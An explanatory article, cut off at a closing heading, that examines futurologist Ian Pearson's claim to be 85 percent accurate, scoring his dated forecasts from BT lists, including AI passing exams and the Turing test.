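# Ian Pearson's forecasting record and his claim to be 85 percent accurate

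## Ian Pearson's forecasts and the case for the 85 percent figure

Ian Pearson is a British futurologist who forecasts technology and its effects on business and daily life. He did this for BT, the British telecommunications company, from 1991 to 2007, and has since run his own small firm, Futurizon. The press often describes him as right about 85 percent of the time when he looks ten years ahead. Many of his forecasts include dates, and by December 2026 enough of those dates had passed to compare the forecasts with events.

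Pearson came to forecasting from engineering. According to *Ian Pearson*, a biography from the speakers' agency Speakers Den, he graduated in applied mathematics and theoretical physics from Queen's University Belfast in 1981 and spent four years at Shorts Missile Systems before joining BT's laboratories as a performance analyst. He later worked there on network design, cybernetics and mobile systems. *Pearson, Ian*, his entry at the World Academy of Art and Science, lists eight books and well over 850 television and radio appearances.

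The simplest part of his method is to extend a known rate of progress. The *2005 BT Technology Timeline* (Neild and Pearson, 2005), a long list of future technologies with expected dates, lists chips with a billion transistors for 2006-2010 and chips with ten billion for 2011-2015. That is a tenfold rise in five years, or a doubling about every eighteen months, roughly the pace the chip industry had already kept for decades.

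Pearson forecasts finished products by combining technologies. *Interview of BT Futurologist Ian Pearson* (Nova, 2006) reprints parts of a conversation in which he described the process. He followed other people's ongoing research, put the pieces together, and asked what companies might make from them in a decade or so. He and his colleagues then discussed which of these products anyone would want and dropped the rest. He said this last step relied only on common sense and some business intuition. His example of an idea to drop was a fully networked home whose owner could close the curtains from the office. Shops now sell blinds that can be closed remotely, though most homes don't have them.

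Forecasts are less accurate when they depend on several developments at once. If a product needs three components, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of being ready in time, the chance that all three are ready is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. Buyers also have to want the product, so a forecaster can predict transistor counts very well and be much less accurate about what people will wear or carry.

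Pearson's forecasts appear in BT lists, journal articles and interviews. He wrote the BT lists with colleagues, who share the credit and blame for them. The journal articles include a set of 200 forecasts for 2020 that he and his BT colleague Peter Cochrane published in January 1995, according to Cerillion's *Back to the future*. In the interviews, the wording is partly the reporter's.

### How to score a forecast

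A hit rate is the share of forecasts already due that came true. It depends on which forecasts one counts and how strictly one judges them. The 85 percent claim concerns the ten-year horizon, meaning forecasts due within ten years of being made. Most entries in the BT lists have a forecast window, the span of years in which the forecaster expects something to happen. For entries made in 2005, the ten-year horizon includes windows up to 2011-2015 but not 2016-2020.

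Each forecast that is due counts as "on time" if what it predicted happened by the end of the window, "late" if it happened afterwards, and "not yet" if it had not happened by December 2026. Under strict counting, only on-time forecasts are correct, while lenient counting also includes late ones.

Suppose a forecaster has made 30 forecasts, of which 20 are due. Twelve came true on time, five came true late, and three have not come true. Strict counting, which includes only the on-time forecasts, gives 12 out of 20, or 60 percent. Lenient counting, which also includes the late ones, gives 17 out of 20, or 85 percent. Once every forecast on a list is due, the lenient score can rise but not fall, because a forecast that has not come true may still do so and would then count as a hit from that point on.

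Forecasters also revise their dates. In 2016 Pearson told Business Insider that smartphones would be obsolete by 2025 and that people would laugh at anyone who still had one. In February 2020, in Infobip's *What Will Mobile Messaging Look Like In 20 Years?*, he moved the date to 2030. The fair approach is to score the original forecast as "not yet" at its original date and treat the new one as a separate forecast that is still open, because otherwise forecasters could avoid a miss by postponing the date.

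### Where the 85 percent comes from

The earliest percentage found so far is BT's. In August 2005 the company announced a new edition of its timeline in *BT's Technology Timeline predicts what the next 50 years hold* (2005), which put the accuracy of the first edition, from the early 1990s, at "between 80-90%". As evidence it cited text messages, email spam and web search engines. It did not say how many forecasts were checked, what counted as correct or who did the counting. The figure also applied to a team's list of forecasts, not to Pearson's alone. Pearson himself was vaguer at about that time. "I usually get it right," he told the travel magazine Travolution in its *Profile*, adding that he hoped to be retired before anyone proved him wrong.

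Pearson gave his own version of the claim in April 2010, in *The Future is 30 Years Away*, a post on his blog Timeguide (Pearson, 2010). He wrote that an experienced forecaster who looks ten years ahead can get "85-90% of it about right". This is a modest claim. The sentence before it limits it to "some areas driven by basic technological progress", which leaves out politics, fashion and most of social life. "About right" allows for things that arrive a little late or in a slightly different form. Pearson was also describing what an experienced forecaster can achieve, not reporting a count of one forecaster's actual results.

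Later articles dropped or changed those limits when they repeated the figure. In 2016, Business Insider's *17 ways technology will change our lives by 2050* called him "a futurist with an 85% accuracy record", without giving a horizon or a source for the record. A blog article, *The Man Who Predicted Text Messaging 25 Years Ago Has Some New Ones* (2018), kept the word "claims" but also omitted the horizon. In February 2018, IFLScience's *Are Humans Really On The Brink Of Achieving Immortality?* gave a longer horizon than before, attributing to him an 85 percent success rate "when looking 10-15 years ahead", and My Modern Met's *Futurologist Predicts Human Immortality Might Be Closer Than You Think* used almost the same phrase. The extra five years make the claim considerably bolder, since errors in a growth rate compound. Both articles were about his forecast of human immortality by 2050,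 which was more than thirty years away, and a ten-year hit rate is not evidence for or against a forecast that far ahead.

Searches found no list in which Pearson or BT marked each forecast right or wrong. One may exist, but none of the articles that repeat the figure cites it. The closest substitute is a passage in the 2010 post that compares six trends in computing with what Pearson and his colleagues had expected. Mobile phones were well ahead, memory, processing speed and storage were about as expected, and bandwidth and AI were behind. Four of the six, or 67 percent, were therefore on or ahead of schedule, though six broad trends are a poor substitute for a sample of dated forecasts.

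In the same post, he admitted other errors. Tablet computers had taken longer than he expected, and virtual reality was "still only embryonic". Satellite navigation had spread in about fifteen years, with very little expectation of its impact before the mid-1990s. A hit rate doesn't include failures to foresee something, because it's calculated only from forecasts that were made.

### The case for the figure

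Pearson's reason for confidence in ten-year forecasts is sounder than the headlines suggest. In 2010 he estimated that many technologies take around thirty years to go from first idea to everyday use. If so, most of what will be ordinary in ten years already has twenty years of work behind it, and someone who reads the research can see it coming. He compared forecasting to looking through fog, where bright lights are visible from far away but details only close up, and he called visibility at ten years "excellent". On this view, forecasting is mostly a matter of paying attention, and a high score on hardware would not be surprising.

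The transistor forecasts support this. Intel sold a processor with more than a billion transistors in 2006, and Oracle's SPARC M7 reached ten billion in 2015, so both entries were on time. In the 2016 interview with Business Insider, Pearson expected drones to carry packages to hospitals by 2018. The American company Zipline was flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda before the end of 2016. This forecast was easy because the technology was nearly ready, but it included a date and was right.

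BT's researchers also had some early encouragement. AFCEA's *British Researchers Plan Future Electronic Society*, an article from around 2000 in the magazine of an American association for military communications, reported on a list of forecasts through 2025 that BT had compiled five years before. Some had already come true, and others were about to, "well ahead of predictions". Cochrane, who by then ran research at BT Networks and Systems, concluded that technology was speeding up. The article does not identify the early arrivals or mention Pearson. Checking a thirty-year list after five years also favors early arrivals, because most of the forecasts that will prove late are not yet due.

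Some of Pearson's forecasts were wrong even on hardware, where extending known rates ought to work best. In February 2006 he told the Irish technology site Silicon Republic that by the end of the year mobile phones would hold 100 gigabytes and Blu-ray discs up to 100 terabytes (*Visions of a Stepford society*, 2006). Phones with that capacity did not go on sale until the following decade. The largest standard Blu-ray disc holds 128 gigabytes, so his figure was nearly 800 times too high. The reporter may have garbled the disc figure, but the phone forecast was wrong over a period of only ten months.

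#### Text messaging

Pearson's admirers mention text messaging more than any of his other successes. The World Academy's biography counts it among his more than 1,900 inventions. Maxim's *Meet the Man Who Sees Networked Brains, Virtual Immortality, and Endless Orgasms* treats it as evidence for his track record. Infobip gives the most precise account, dating his idea to October 1991 and explaining that he meant people to type on the keypads of landline phones. His employer did not believe it would catch on.

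The evidence does not support crediting Pearson with inventing text messaging. According to IET's *How a Christmas greeting changed the world*, messaging was part of the plan for GSM, the European standard for digital mobile phones, from its beginnings in 1982. *The Birth of Text Messaging* (Holley, 2026), a talk by a BT engineer who worked on the standard, dates the inclusion of written messages in GSM to February 1985. By 1991 the engineers were settling how long a message could be. The network's signalling channel allowed packets of 272 bytes. Network headers took 96 of these and the message's own header took 36, which left 140 bytes, enough for the familiar 160 characters at seven bits each. Late that year Holley had to stop a proposal for more headers, which would have cut the limit to 116 characters.

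When Pearson had his idea, a colleague was already working out the length of a text message. Neil Papworth, a software engineer, sent the first one to a Vodafone director on 3 December 1992, fourteen months after Pearson's idea, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The First Text Message, Sent Twenty Years Ago, Was 'Merry Christmas'* (2012). Pearson may well have thought of texting from landlines on his own. He can fairly claim to have forecast that ordinary people would want to send each other short written messages, at a time when his managers doubted it. That forecast was on time, since texting was a mass habit in Britain within ten years.

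#### The active contact lens

Pearson described to Silicon Republic an active contact lens, which contains electronics and would work with a device in the wearer's pocket to lay images and text over the real world. He said it would be feasible in 2010 and on the market by 2015. This matches the 2005 timeline, in which Neild and Pearson predicted it for 2011-2015.

No such lens was on sale by the end of 2015. Maxim pointed to Google's contact lens project as a sign that Pearson had predicted the future, but that lens was meant to measure glucose in tears and had no display, and its developers shelved it in 2018. Mojo Vision, a Californian company, got further and built a prototype with a tiny working display, but stopped development in January 2023 for lack of money. The forecast is therefore late at best, and probably has not come true yet.

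The timeline's entry reads only "Active contact lens," and the Swiss company Sensimed was selling a lens with a pressure sensor for glaucoma patients in Europe before 2015. A reader who scores only that wording can call the forecast on time, but one who scores what Pearson told the reporter cannot.

#### The Hyperloop and other early ideas

Pearson's supporters also credit him with the Hyperloop, a train that runs in a tube with most of the air pumped out, which they date to 2006. That is seven years before Elon Musk published his design under that name in 2013, but engineers had proposed trains in evacuated tubes since the early twentieth century. No Hyperloop carries paying passengers, so the idea can hardly count as a forecast that has come true yet. In 2016 Pearson told Business Insider that he expected a short line between two cities in five to six years, or by 2022. Hyperloop One, the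 company whose test run had prompted the question, closed at the end of 2023.

Two further credits, for forecasting music subscription services in 1991 and the wristwatch computer in 1994, involve products that hundreds of millions of people now use. But Seiko had already sold a wrist computer in 1984, ten years before Pearson's forecast, and neither credit includes a forecast window. If Pearson meant the ten-year horizon, music subscriptions arrived at about its limit, when Rhapsody began selling streaming subscriptions in the United States in December 2001, and the Apple Watch came about eleven years too late, in 2015. If he gave no date, neither forecast can be counted in a hit rate, because neither could have been late.

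## Why sceptics doubt the figure

The most basic objection to the 85 percent figure is that nobody can check it, because no list of the forecasts behind it seems to be public. What the figure covers is also unclear. CNN spoke to Pearson for a look back at old forecasts for 2020 and reported his claim that around 85 percent of his predictions come true. That version does not limit the claim to a ten-year horizon or to basic technology.

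Memory is less reliable than a list of forecasts and their outcomes, especially when journalists keep asking Pearson about text messaging and seldom ask about the forecasts that failed. Pearson can reply that he never offered the figure as the result of a count, and that someone who has made forecasts for decades may well have a fair idea of how often they are right.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil claims 86 percent accuracy, and in his case the figure comes from a count. The tally lists 115 of 147 forecasts as correct and another 12 as near enough, meaning a year or two off, which makes 127 out of 147. Without those 12, the figure would be 78 percent. One critic graded a list of Kurzweil's forecasts that a supporter had cited as evidence and found 7 percent correct. The critic was severe, giving no professional futurist more than 10 percent, and did not grade Pearson. Forecasts that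 were a year or two off cannot explain the gap between 86 and 7 percent. Most of it probably comes from how generously each side interpreted the wording.

Mark Anderson, who publishes ten technology predictions every year, has a reputed success rate of 94 percent. Van de Casteele (2016), in *2015 Technology Predictions*, calculated a rate of about 60 percent for one year's list and lower rates for earlier ones. Anderson's predictions covered only one year ahead, so a short horizon does not by itself make a claimed success rate reliable.

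### What goes into a hit rate

Sceptics also suspect that admirers pick the successes afterwards. Pearson named text messaging and the dominance of social media to CNN as two of his best calls. But he and Cochrane made 200 forecasts in their 1995 list alone, and a forecaster who got only one in five of those right would still have 40 successes. In Pearson's defence, interviewers ask for examples, and he volunteers some failures. He told CNN, for instance, that the rise in public concern about climate change had surprised him. But a few remembered hits and misses are not a representative sample of his forecasts.

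The 85 percent figure also counts easy forecasts as much as bold ones. A list of 17 near-certainties and three long shots scores 85 percent even if every long shot fails. In the 2005 timeline, Neild and Pearson expected the world's population to reach 7 billion in 2008-2012. It did so in 2011, but demographers could already have predicted this. They also expected less than 20 percent of the British workforce to be in manufacturing by 2006-2010, which was already true when the list came out. They also forecast satellites reflecting sunlight onto northern cities and a solar chimney 1.5 kilometers tall, both for 2008-2012, and commercial power stations running on magma for 2011-2015, none of which exists.

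Pearson could fairly answer that planners need the dull forecasts too, and that leaving them out would give a bad picture of the future. The way to allow for them is to compare a forecaster's score with what any informed person would have scored on the same list at the time. Nobody seems to have done this for Pearson.

His phrase "about right" leaves open how late a forecast may be. Neild and Pearson expected a quarter of British workers to telework at least two days a week by 2006-2010. Remote work reached that level only with the pandemic in 2020, ten years after the forecast period ended. In 2000, BT had more cautiously forecast that 25 percent would be working from home in 2025. *Prediction vs reality* (2025), a check of old forecasts for that year by the market research company GWI, found 37 percent working remotely in a typical week. Both forecasts count as successes under lenient scoring,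 but Neild and Pearson's would have badly misled a company deciding how much office space to rent in 2010.

The best defence of late forecasts is that the direction often matters more than the date, since a company that prepares for a technology five years early will still be prepared when it arrives. Pearson told CNN that AI had progressed about 35 or 40 percent more slowly than he and his colleagues expected, and he partly blamed the recession. At that rate, ten years of expected progress take between 15 and 17 years. But recessions happen about once a decade, so a ten-year forecast ought to allow for one.

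The lists also give no probabilities, so a reader cannot check whether, for example, about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent chance came true. One common measure of such forecasts, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25. One who says 85 percent every time scores 0.0225 for each hit and 0.7225 for each miss, and so averages below 0.25 only if more than about 68 percent of the events happen.

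Pearson has said that he soon found computer models of limited use, because nobody knows all the variables, and that he prefers to reason with vague values. Exact percentages would fit poorly with that method. His time windows, which cover five years for the near future and whole decades from the 2020s on, express some uncertainty about when something would happen. They don't show how sure he was that it would happen at all.

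### The disclaimer in the 2005 timeline

Neild and Pearson wrote of the listed technologies in their introduction, "We are just saying they are possible". They noted that people around the world used the timeline to start workshops and brainstorms. They suggested that readers ask whether each entry was likely, whether its date was too soon or too late, and whether the idea was ludicrous or frightening, and then debate what it would mean for their own lives and businesses.

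A list of forecasts doesn't need a high hit rate to be useful. *What we got wrong*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), defends foresight in much the same way, as a creative exercise that can be useful without being fully accurate. A retailer who spent an afternoon in 2005 on the entry about personalized advertising would have learned something whether or not the predicted date proved right.

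The list is hard to score because a statement that something is possible does not become false when the thing fails to happen. Nobody built the satellites that were to light up northern cities, but that doesn't show they were impossible. If such failures don't count against the list, successes can't count in its favour either. Yet BT did count successes when it put the accuracy of the first edition at 80 to 90 percent, in the month the list came out. The list is also inconsistent, since the sentence before the disclaimer refers to "what we are predicting will happen".

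When CNN asked Pearson about "active skin", meaning electronics printed onto the body, he again defended his forecast by saying the technology was possible. In 2009 he had predicted that by 2020 people would be wearing it to monitor their health and perhaps to record nerve signals and replay them later, so that someone away from home could feel a partner's cuddle. The 2005 timeline dates active skin to 2008-2012. Stick-on glucose sensors are now common, but nerve recordings of a cuddle are not on sale. Pearson told CNN that he and others had seen how to make active skin nearly 20 years earlier, but that too few engineers and companies had taken it up. He may be right about the engineering. But his method, as he described it in 2006, included asking what companies would make and what people would want, so the lack of interest from companies counts against his forecast.

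### The 1995 list, thirty years later

The nearest thing to an outside check of Pearson's record covers part of his 1995 list with Cochrane. In 2025 Cerillion, which makes software for telecoms operators, examined nine dated items from the list. The verdicts below rate each item as on time, late or not yet, based on the events Cerillion describes.

| Forecast | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
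| Broadband ISDN and ATM switches in widespread use | 1998 | Operators used ATM inside their networks; broadband ISDN faded away | Not yet |
| Virtual reality in living rooms | 1999 | First home headset with any commercial success in 2013 | Late |
| Computers faster than 10 teraflops | 2004 | ASCI White reached a peak of 12.3 teraflops in 2001 | On time |
| Natural-language information retrieval at home | 2005 | Ask Jeeves in 1996, with poor results; Siri in 2011 | Late, arguably on time |
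| Many scattered people sharing a virtual space | 2005 | Second Life in 2003, on ordinary screens; VRChat in 2017 | Arguably on time |
| Speech at 2-4 kbit/s as good as an analogue telephone | 2008 | Newer software gives intelligible speech at this rate | Arguably late |
| Personal numbering (one number for all of a person's phones and accounts) | 2009 | Some countries tried it; it never caught on | Not yet |
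| Speech dialling, with recognition in the telephone exchange | 2011 | Recognition is everywhere, but on devices and in the cloud | Arguable |
| Three-dimensional video conferencing | 2023 | Working demonstrations from 2021; still experimental | Arguable |

Only the first five forecasts were due within ten years, so only they bear directly on Pearson's claim. Broadband ISDN was a planned digital telephone network for video and data, and ATM was a way of switching traffic by cutting it into small packets of equal size. Internet technology overtook both, so both count as misses. The supercomputer forecast was clearly on time. There is a good case that Second Life fulfilled the forecast of shared virtual spaces, unless that forecast was for headsets. The case for natural-language retrieval is weaker because it rests on Ask Jeeves, a search engine that took questions in plain English but often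 answered them badly. The score is one out of five, or 20 percent, under strict counting, and three out of five, or 60 percent, if both arguable items count.

Lenient counting gives four out of five, or 80 percent, which is close to Pearson's figure. But it counts living-room virtual reality as correct, even though that was forecast for four years ahead and took about eighteen, which is hardly "about right". Neild and Pearson listed living-area virtual reality again in 2005 for 2011-2015, which was much more accurate. Anyone who scores only the latest edition of a list will miss the earlier error.

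Under lenient counting, between four (44 percent) and seven (78 percent) of the nine items are hits. Counting seven requires a generous reading of the forecasts for low-rate speech, speech dialling and video conferencing.

These numbers are weak evidence either way. Cerillion selected only nine of the 200 items, and it did so because they were about telecoms technology, not at random. A forecaster who is right 85 percent of the time would get three or fewer out of five about 16 percent of the time, so the better strict score is compatible with the claim. The same forecaster would get one or fewer out of five only about once in 450 tries. Both calculations assume the forecasts were independent, but two of these five depended on virtual reality.

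Cerillion also credits Cochrane and Pearson with seven successes for which it gives no dates. It accepts that everyone in advanced countries is computer literate, that virtual companies dominate, that electronic shopping is normal, that electronic cash has largely replaced coins and paper, that electronic addiction is a serious problem, and that distance learning is widespread. It particularly admires the forecast that networks would still be a bottleneck for some services. Adding these seven to the most generous score for the dated items gives 14 out of 16, or 88 percent. But Cerillion also calls three forecasts fanciful: deep underground cities, economically powerful "cyber-nations" and regular crewed missions to Mars. Including them lowers the score to 14 out of 19, or 74 percent.

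Some of the forecasts counted as successes are also doubtful. GWI found that four in ten consumers worldwide still prefer to pay in cash, and in 2005 Neild and Pearson themselves did not expect 95 percent of people in advanced countries to be computer literate until the 2030s. Other forecasts were half right. Tech Monitor reported that BT's scientists expected optical switches to make ATM switches obsolete by 2020. ATM did become obsolete, but mainly because of internet and Ethernet equipment. Cerillion's page includes the journal issue containing the original article, so all 200 forecasts could be checked, but nobody appears to have published a full count.

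### How other forecasters have scored

A better-designed test was applied to an older list of forecasts, the 100 technical innovations that the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener in 1967 thought very likely by 2000. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright later had eight experts independently rate each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 3 meant one that had not happened yet, and a 5 meant one that left the expert wondering what the forecasters were thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, so innovations that arrived late generally failed. About 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The business use of computers did very well and human hibernation very badly, and the experts disagreed most about vague entries, such as new techniques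 for keeping fit.

Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates, and Muehlhauser concludes that they probably meant this as a hit rate. They put the odds of 25 less likely innovations, listed separately, at between one to five and five to one, or 17 to 83 percent. They must therefore have thought the main hundred more than 83 percent likely. On that reading, two leading futurists expected about twice as many successes as they got. The panel did not rate Pearson, and Kahn and Wiener were looking 33 years ahead, so the result does not estimate his ten-year score, but it is a reason not to accept a futurist's own estimate without a count of hits and misses.

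Karnofsky (2022) takes a more favorable view in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes, about three science fiction writers who made forecasts 30 or more years ahead. He judged that Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were right about half the time and Robert Heinlein nearer 35 percent. He thought Asimov's result very impressive because the forecasts were not obvious, which suggests that getting half of a set of hard questions right can be more impressive than getting 85 percent of easy ones right.

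Readers of the essay soon disputed individual scores. Heinlein had written in 1949 that a radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. The person who compiled the data first marked this correct, then changed it to ambiguous after a reader objected. The same reader replied that it was a complete miss. They also disagreed about Heinlein's remark that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door for anyone who paid. The compiler thought it meant cheap tickets for ordinary people, while the reader thought it meant only that the technology would be ready if someone funded it. Pearson's forecast of active skin raises the same question of whether a technology must be available to ordinary people or only technically ready.

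### The end of the smartphone

Pearson's forecast that smartphones would be obsolete by 2025 is easier to judge. The speakers' agency Champions Speakers dates it to 2017, though he told Business Insider much the same in 2016. It was about technology and looked eight or nine years ahead, so it falls within the ten-year horizon. GWI quotes it alongside similar forecasts from 2016 and 2017 and notes that almost everyone still has a smartphone, while only one consumer in twenty owns a virtual reality headset. GWI's verdict is "not yet", and smartphones are still not obsolete as of December 2026.

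GWI also found that lists from the 1990s predicted 2025 better than average, while one from 2020 got nothing right. Pearson's comparison with fog, in which nearby things are clearer, would suggest the opposite. GWI attributes the result to forecasters concentrating too much on whatever is happening at the time, such as the pandemic in 2020 or the success of the game Pokémon GO in 2016. However, its sample included many forecasts about society, and Pearson's claim is only about technology.

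According to KnowTechie's *Futurist says smartphones will be extinct by 2040. We’re calling B.S*, by about 2023 Pearson expected new phone releases to slow to a trickle by 2025, mixed-reality devices to start replacing phones by 2030, and phones to be extinct by 2040. That put the end of the smartphone about seventeen years away, compared with eight or nine in his earlier forecast. Matthew Hughes, who wrote the article, agreed that manufacturers would release fewer models, but attributed this to people keeping their phones longer. He doubted the rest, arguing that people like large, sharp screens, don't want to dictate private messages on a train, and dislike having face-worn cameras pointed at them.

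Hughes is one of very few named journalists to have examined Pearson's forecasts critically, and he dealt with only a handful. He said this forecast reached him through publicity for Back Market, which sells refurbished electronics. He wrote that companies often pay a spokesperson to say something provocative, and overworked journalists repeat it. If so, Pearson's most quoted forecasts may be bolder than the advice he gives to clients, and a score based on headlines would be unfair to him. One famous miss doesn't refute the 85 percent figure, since a forecaster with that record would still be wrong three times in every twenty.

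## What his dated forecasts said AI would do

The 2005 timeline that Pearson edited with Ian Neild includes 37 entries on artificial intelligence and artificial life due by the end of 2015. Checking all of them is a fairer test than citing one famous miss. If 85 percent were correct, there would be about 31 successes and six failures.

Under strict counting, at least seven of the 37 forecasts did not come true on time. By the end of 2010, most people could still easily tell chatbots from humans. By the end of 2012, no AI had passed a GCSE, the exam that most English pupils take at 16, and few if any medicines came in fruit. By the end of 2015, no AI had passed an A level, the highest-earning celebrity was human, far fewer than a quarter of television celebrities were synthetic, and biologists had not assembled a multi-celled organism from scratch. Even if the other 30 forecasts had all come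 true on time, the score would be 81 percent.

Some of his dated forecasts came true. South Korea treated online gaming addiction as a national problem in 2011, when it banned children from playing late at night, and in 2008 a British woman filed for divorce over her husband's affair in Second Life. But neither forecast was about what AI could do.

The table below covers checkable entries that name an AI's ability, role or legal standing. It adds three from other parts of the timeline, on supercomputers, driverless cars and androids, and leaves out near-duplicates and minor entries such as AI football managers. Neild and Pearson's forecast of AI classroom assistants by 2008-2012 is also left out, though it would have helped their record, because American schools were already using tutoring software that came out of AI research. Each entry is judged as a forecast, despite the disclaimer that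 the list only described possibilities.

| Forecast | Window | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent of people cannot tell chatbots from humans | 2006-2010 | Judges failed to pick out some models from 2025 | Late |
| AI passes GCSE | 2008-2012 | Minerva reached a pass standard in maths in 2022 | Late |
| AI passes A level | 2011-2015 | GPT-3.5 reached a pass standard in physics in 2023 | Late |
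| Supercomputers exceed one exaflop | 2011-2015 | Frontier did so in 2022 | Late |
| Highest-earning celebrity is synthetic | 2011-2015 | The top earners are still human | Not yet |
| AI gains a degree | 2013-2017 | GPT-4 could do most of the work by 2024, but holds no degree | Arguably late |
| AI teachers get better results than most human ones | 2013-2017 | Good results in single trials only | Not yet |
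| Machines write most software | 2013-2017 | True of the leading AI laboratories by 2026 | Arguably late |
| People notice AI as a cause of redundancy | 2013-2017 | A Japanese insurer replaced 34 staff in 2017 | On time |
| AI gains a master's degree | 2016-2020 | AI can do the academic work by 2026, but holds no degree | Arguably late |
| An electronic life form has basic rights | 2016-2020 | No legislature has granted any | Not yet |
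| AI member of parliament | 2016-2020 | None | Not yet |
| Fully self-driving cars | 2016-2020 | Public driverless taxis in Phoenix from October 2020 | Arguably on time |
| Androids are 10 percent of the population | 2016-2020 | Still rare | Not yet |

### From GCSE to degree

Pearson was already predicting that robots would pass exams before the 2005 timeline. Wakefield (2002), in *Peering into the future*, reported for the BBC that he expected the first robot to have passed its GCSEs by 2010. It would be ready for A levels, which pupils take at 18, a few years later, and for a degree a few years after that. He thought it would have to print its answers because speaking them would probably break the exam rules. He also said that by 2006 people would be able to get responses from a robot to general questions it had not been prepared for. Search engines already gave responses of a sort, but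 the first convincing public demonstration came in February 2011, when IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy!

Computers were still poor at GCSE maths in 2019. *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019) describes how researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a neural network on millions of maths problems and then tested it on 40 questions from exams for British 16-year-olds, leaving out any with graphs, tables or figures. It got 14 right, equivalent to a grade E. The network could add long strings of different numbers, but its answer for the sum of seven ones was six. An E was officially a pass, so a generous reader could say the forecast came true then, but colleges and employers usually wanted at least a C.

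The first clear pass came in June 2022. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports that Minerva, a Google language model trained further on mathematical text, got 38 of 46 marks on a higher-tier GCSE paper from 2019, with questions that depended on images left out. The full paper was worth 80 marks, so Minerva would have scored 47.5 percent even with no marks for the missing questions. A standard pass at that tier usually requires well under a third of the marks. This was only one paper in one subject, but Fanatical Futurist's *ChatGPT aces UK GCSE History exams to astound teachers and create dilemmas* (2023) soon reported strong answers in history too. The pass therefore came nine and a half years later than the 2005 forecast, and eleven and a half years later than the one Pearson gave the BBC.

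A levels followed in 2023, when Yeadon and Hardy put 1,337 physics questions to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT (*The Impact of AI in Physics Education*). It averaged 83.4 percent at GCSE, 63.8 percent at A level and 37.4 percent on first-year university questions. The A-level score is a comfortable pass, but it came nearly eight years after the window closed. By October 2024 a newer model, o1-preview, was close to full marks on a similar exam, the maths final for the highest level of Dutch secondary school, although it could not process the figures (*System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model*, 2024).

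University exams were only slightly harder. In *Exploring Durham University Physics exams with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 averaged 49.4 percent on papers from the first year to master's level. A typical British pass mark for a bachelor's degree is 40 percent. Pimbblet and Morrell (2024), in *Can ChatGPT pass a physics degree?*, then tried GPT-4 on every exam and piece of coursework in the physics degree at the University of Hull. They used what they called maximal cheating, rewording questions, splitting them into parts and asking for longer answers, but they did not correct the output. GPT-4 scored 93 percent in one quantum mechanics module and 45 percent in an astronomy one. Excluding the compulsory laboratory work and the oral exam on the final project, it would have earned an upper second overall, the grade below a first. They finished prompting it in February 2024, six years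 after the forecast window for AI to earn a degree had closed.

The delays were shorter for the harder exams. Measured from August 2005, when the timeline came out, progress was about 56 percent slower than Neild and Pearson expected for the GCSE, 43 percent slower for the A level and 33 percent slower for the degree. Pearson's own estimate to CNN, 35 or 40 percent, is about right for the later two exams but too low for the GCSE. The timeline put the exams in the right order but too far apart. Its windows for the GCSE and the degree end five years apart, while AI went from one standard to the other in about 20 months.

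### Doing the work and holding the qualification

None of these models holds a GCSE, an A level or a degree. JCQ, which represents the British exam boards, says students cannot get credit for work that is not their own, and the boards have no arrangement for a candidate that is not a person. Duffy, as head of an exam board, pointed out in *Did a robot help your A-level child to cheat?* that nobody can summon a chatbot to an exam hall.

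In the timeline, an AI "passes" its GCSE and A level but "gains" its degree and master's. A good enough exam script arguably counts as passing, while gaining a degree seems to require a university to award it. Even without that requirement, GPT-4 would have failed at Hull. Pimbblet and Morrell gave it nothing for the oral exam and between 0 and 30 percent for laboratory skills, because it could not handle equipment.

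Written coursework is no longer much of an obstacle. Researchers at the University of Reading submitted unedited ChatGPT answers to undergraduate psychology assessments. The answers went undetected and scored half a grade higher than those of real students, according to Times Higher Education's *AI exam answers undetected and outperform students at UK campus* (2024). In early 2026, Scapin's *Agentic AI Can Complete Whole Courses for Students. Now What?* drew attention to an AI agent called Einstein that could log in to a university's teaching site and complete entire online courses. That August, an MIT committee concluded that AI can "produce credible solutions and provide reasonable responses to almost any written assignment" in the undergraduate curriculum, Higher Ed Dive reported. An agent could probably finish an online degree today, but the degree would be awarded to a student, and the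 university would consider it cheating.

### Passing for human

The usual way to check the chatbot forecast is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. Neild and Pearson's forecast left 5 percent of the population able to tell a chatbot from a person. If those 5 percent were always right and everyone else guessed, 52.5 percent of judgments would be correct.

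*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a test that used five-minute conversations. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, for the human 73 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Among the baseline systems, GPT-4o fooled them only 21 percent of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s.

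Five minutes is a short conversation, and experiments without a time limit have had mixed results. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, by Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), only one participant mistook the model for a person. But they tested GPT-4, an older model. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, a language with relatively little training data, in games that lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They expected their 36 judges to identify it, but in the final assessments 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

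Of the judges who decided, 52 percent were right, almost exactly what the forecast requires. But there were so few judges that the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 35 to 68 percent. At 68 percent, more than a third of people would be able to tell the model from a person. Judges who relied on slang and other language features were wrong more often than right, while those who probed for known weaknesses of language models did better. The forecast is best counted as coming true about 14 years late, and only for models posing as people.

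### Jobs, teachers and celebrities

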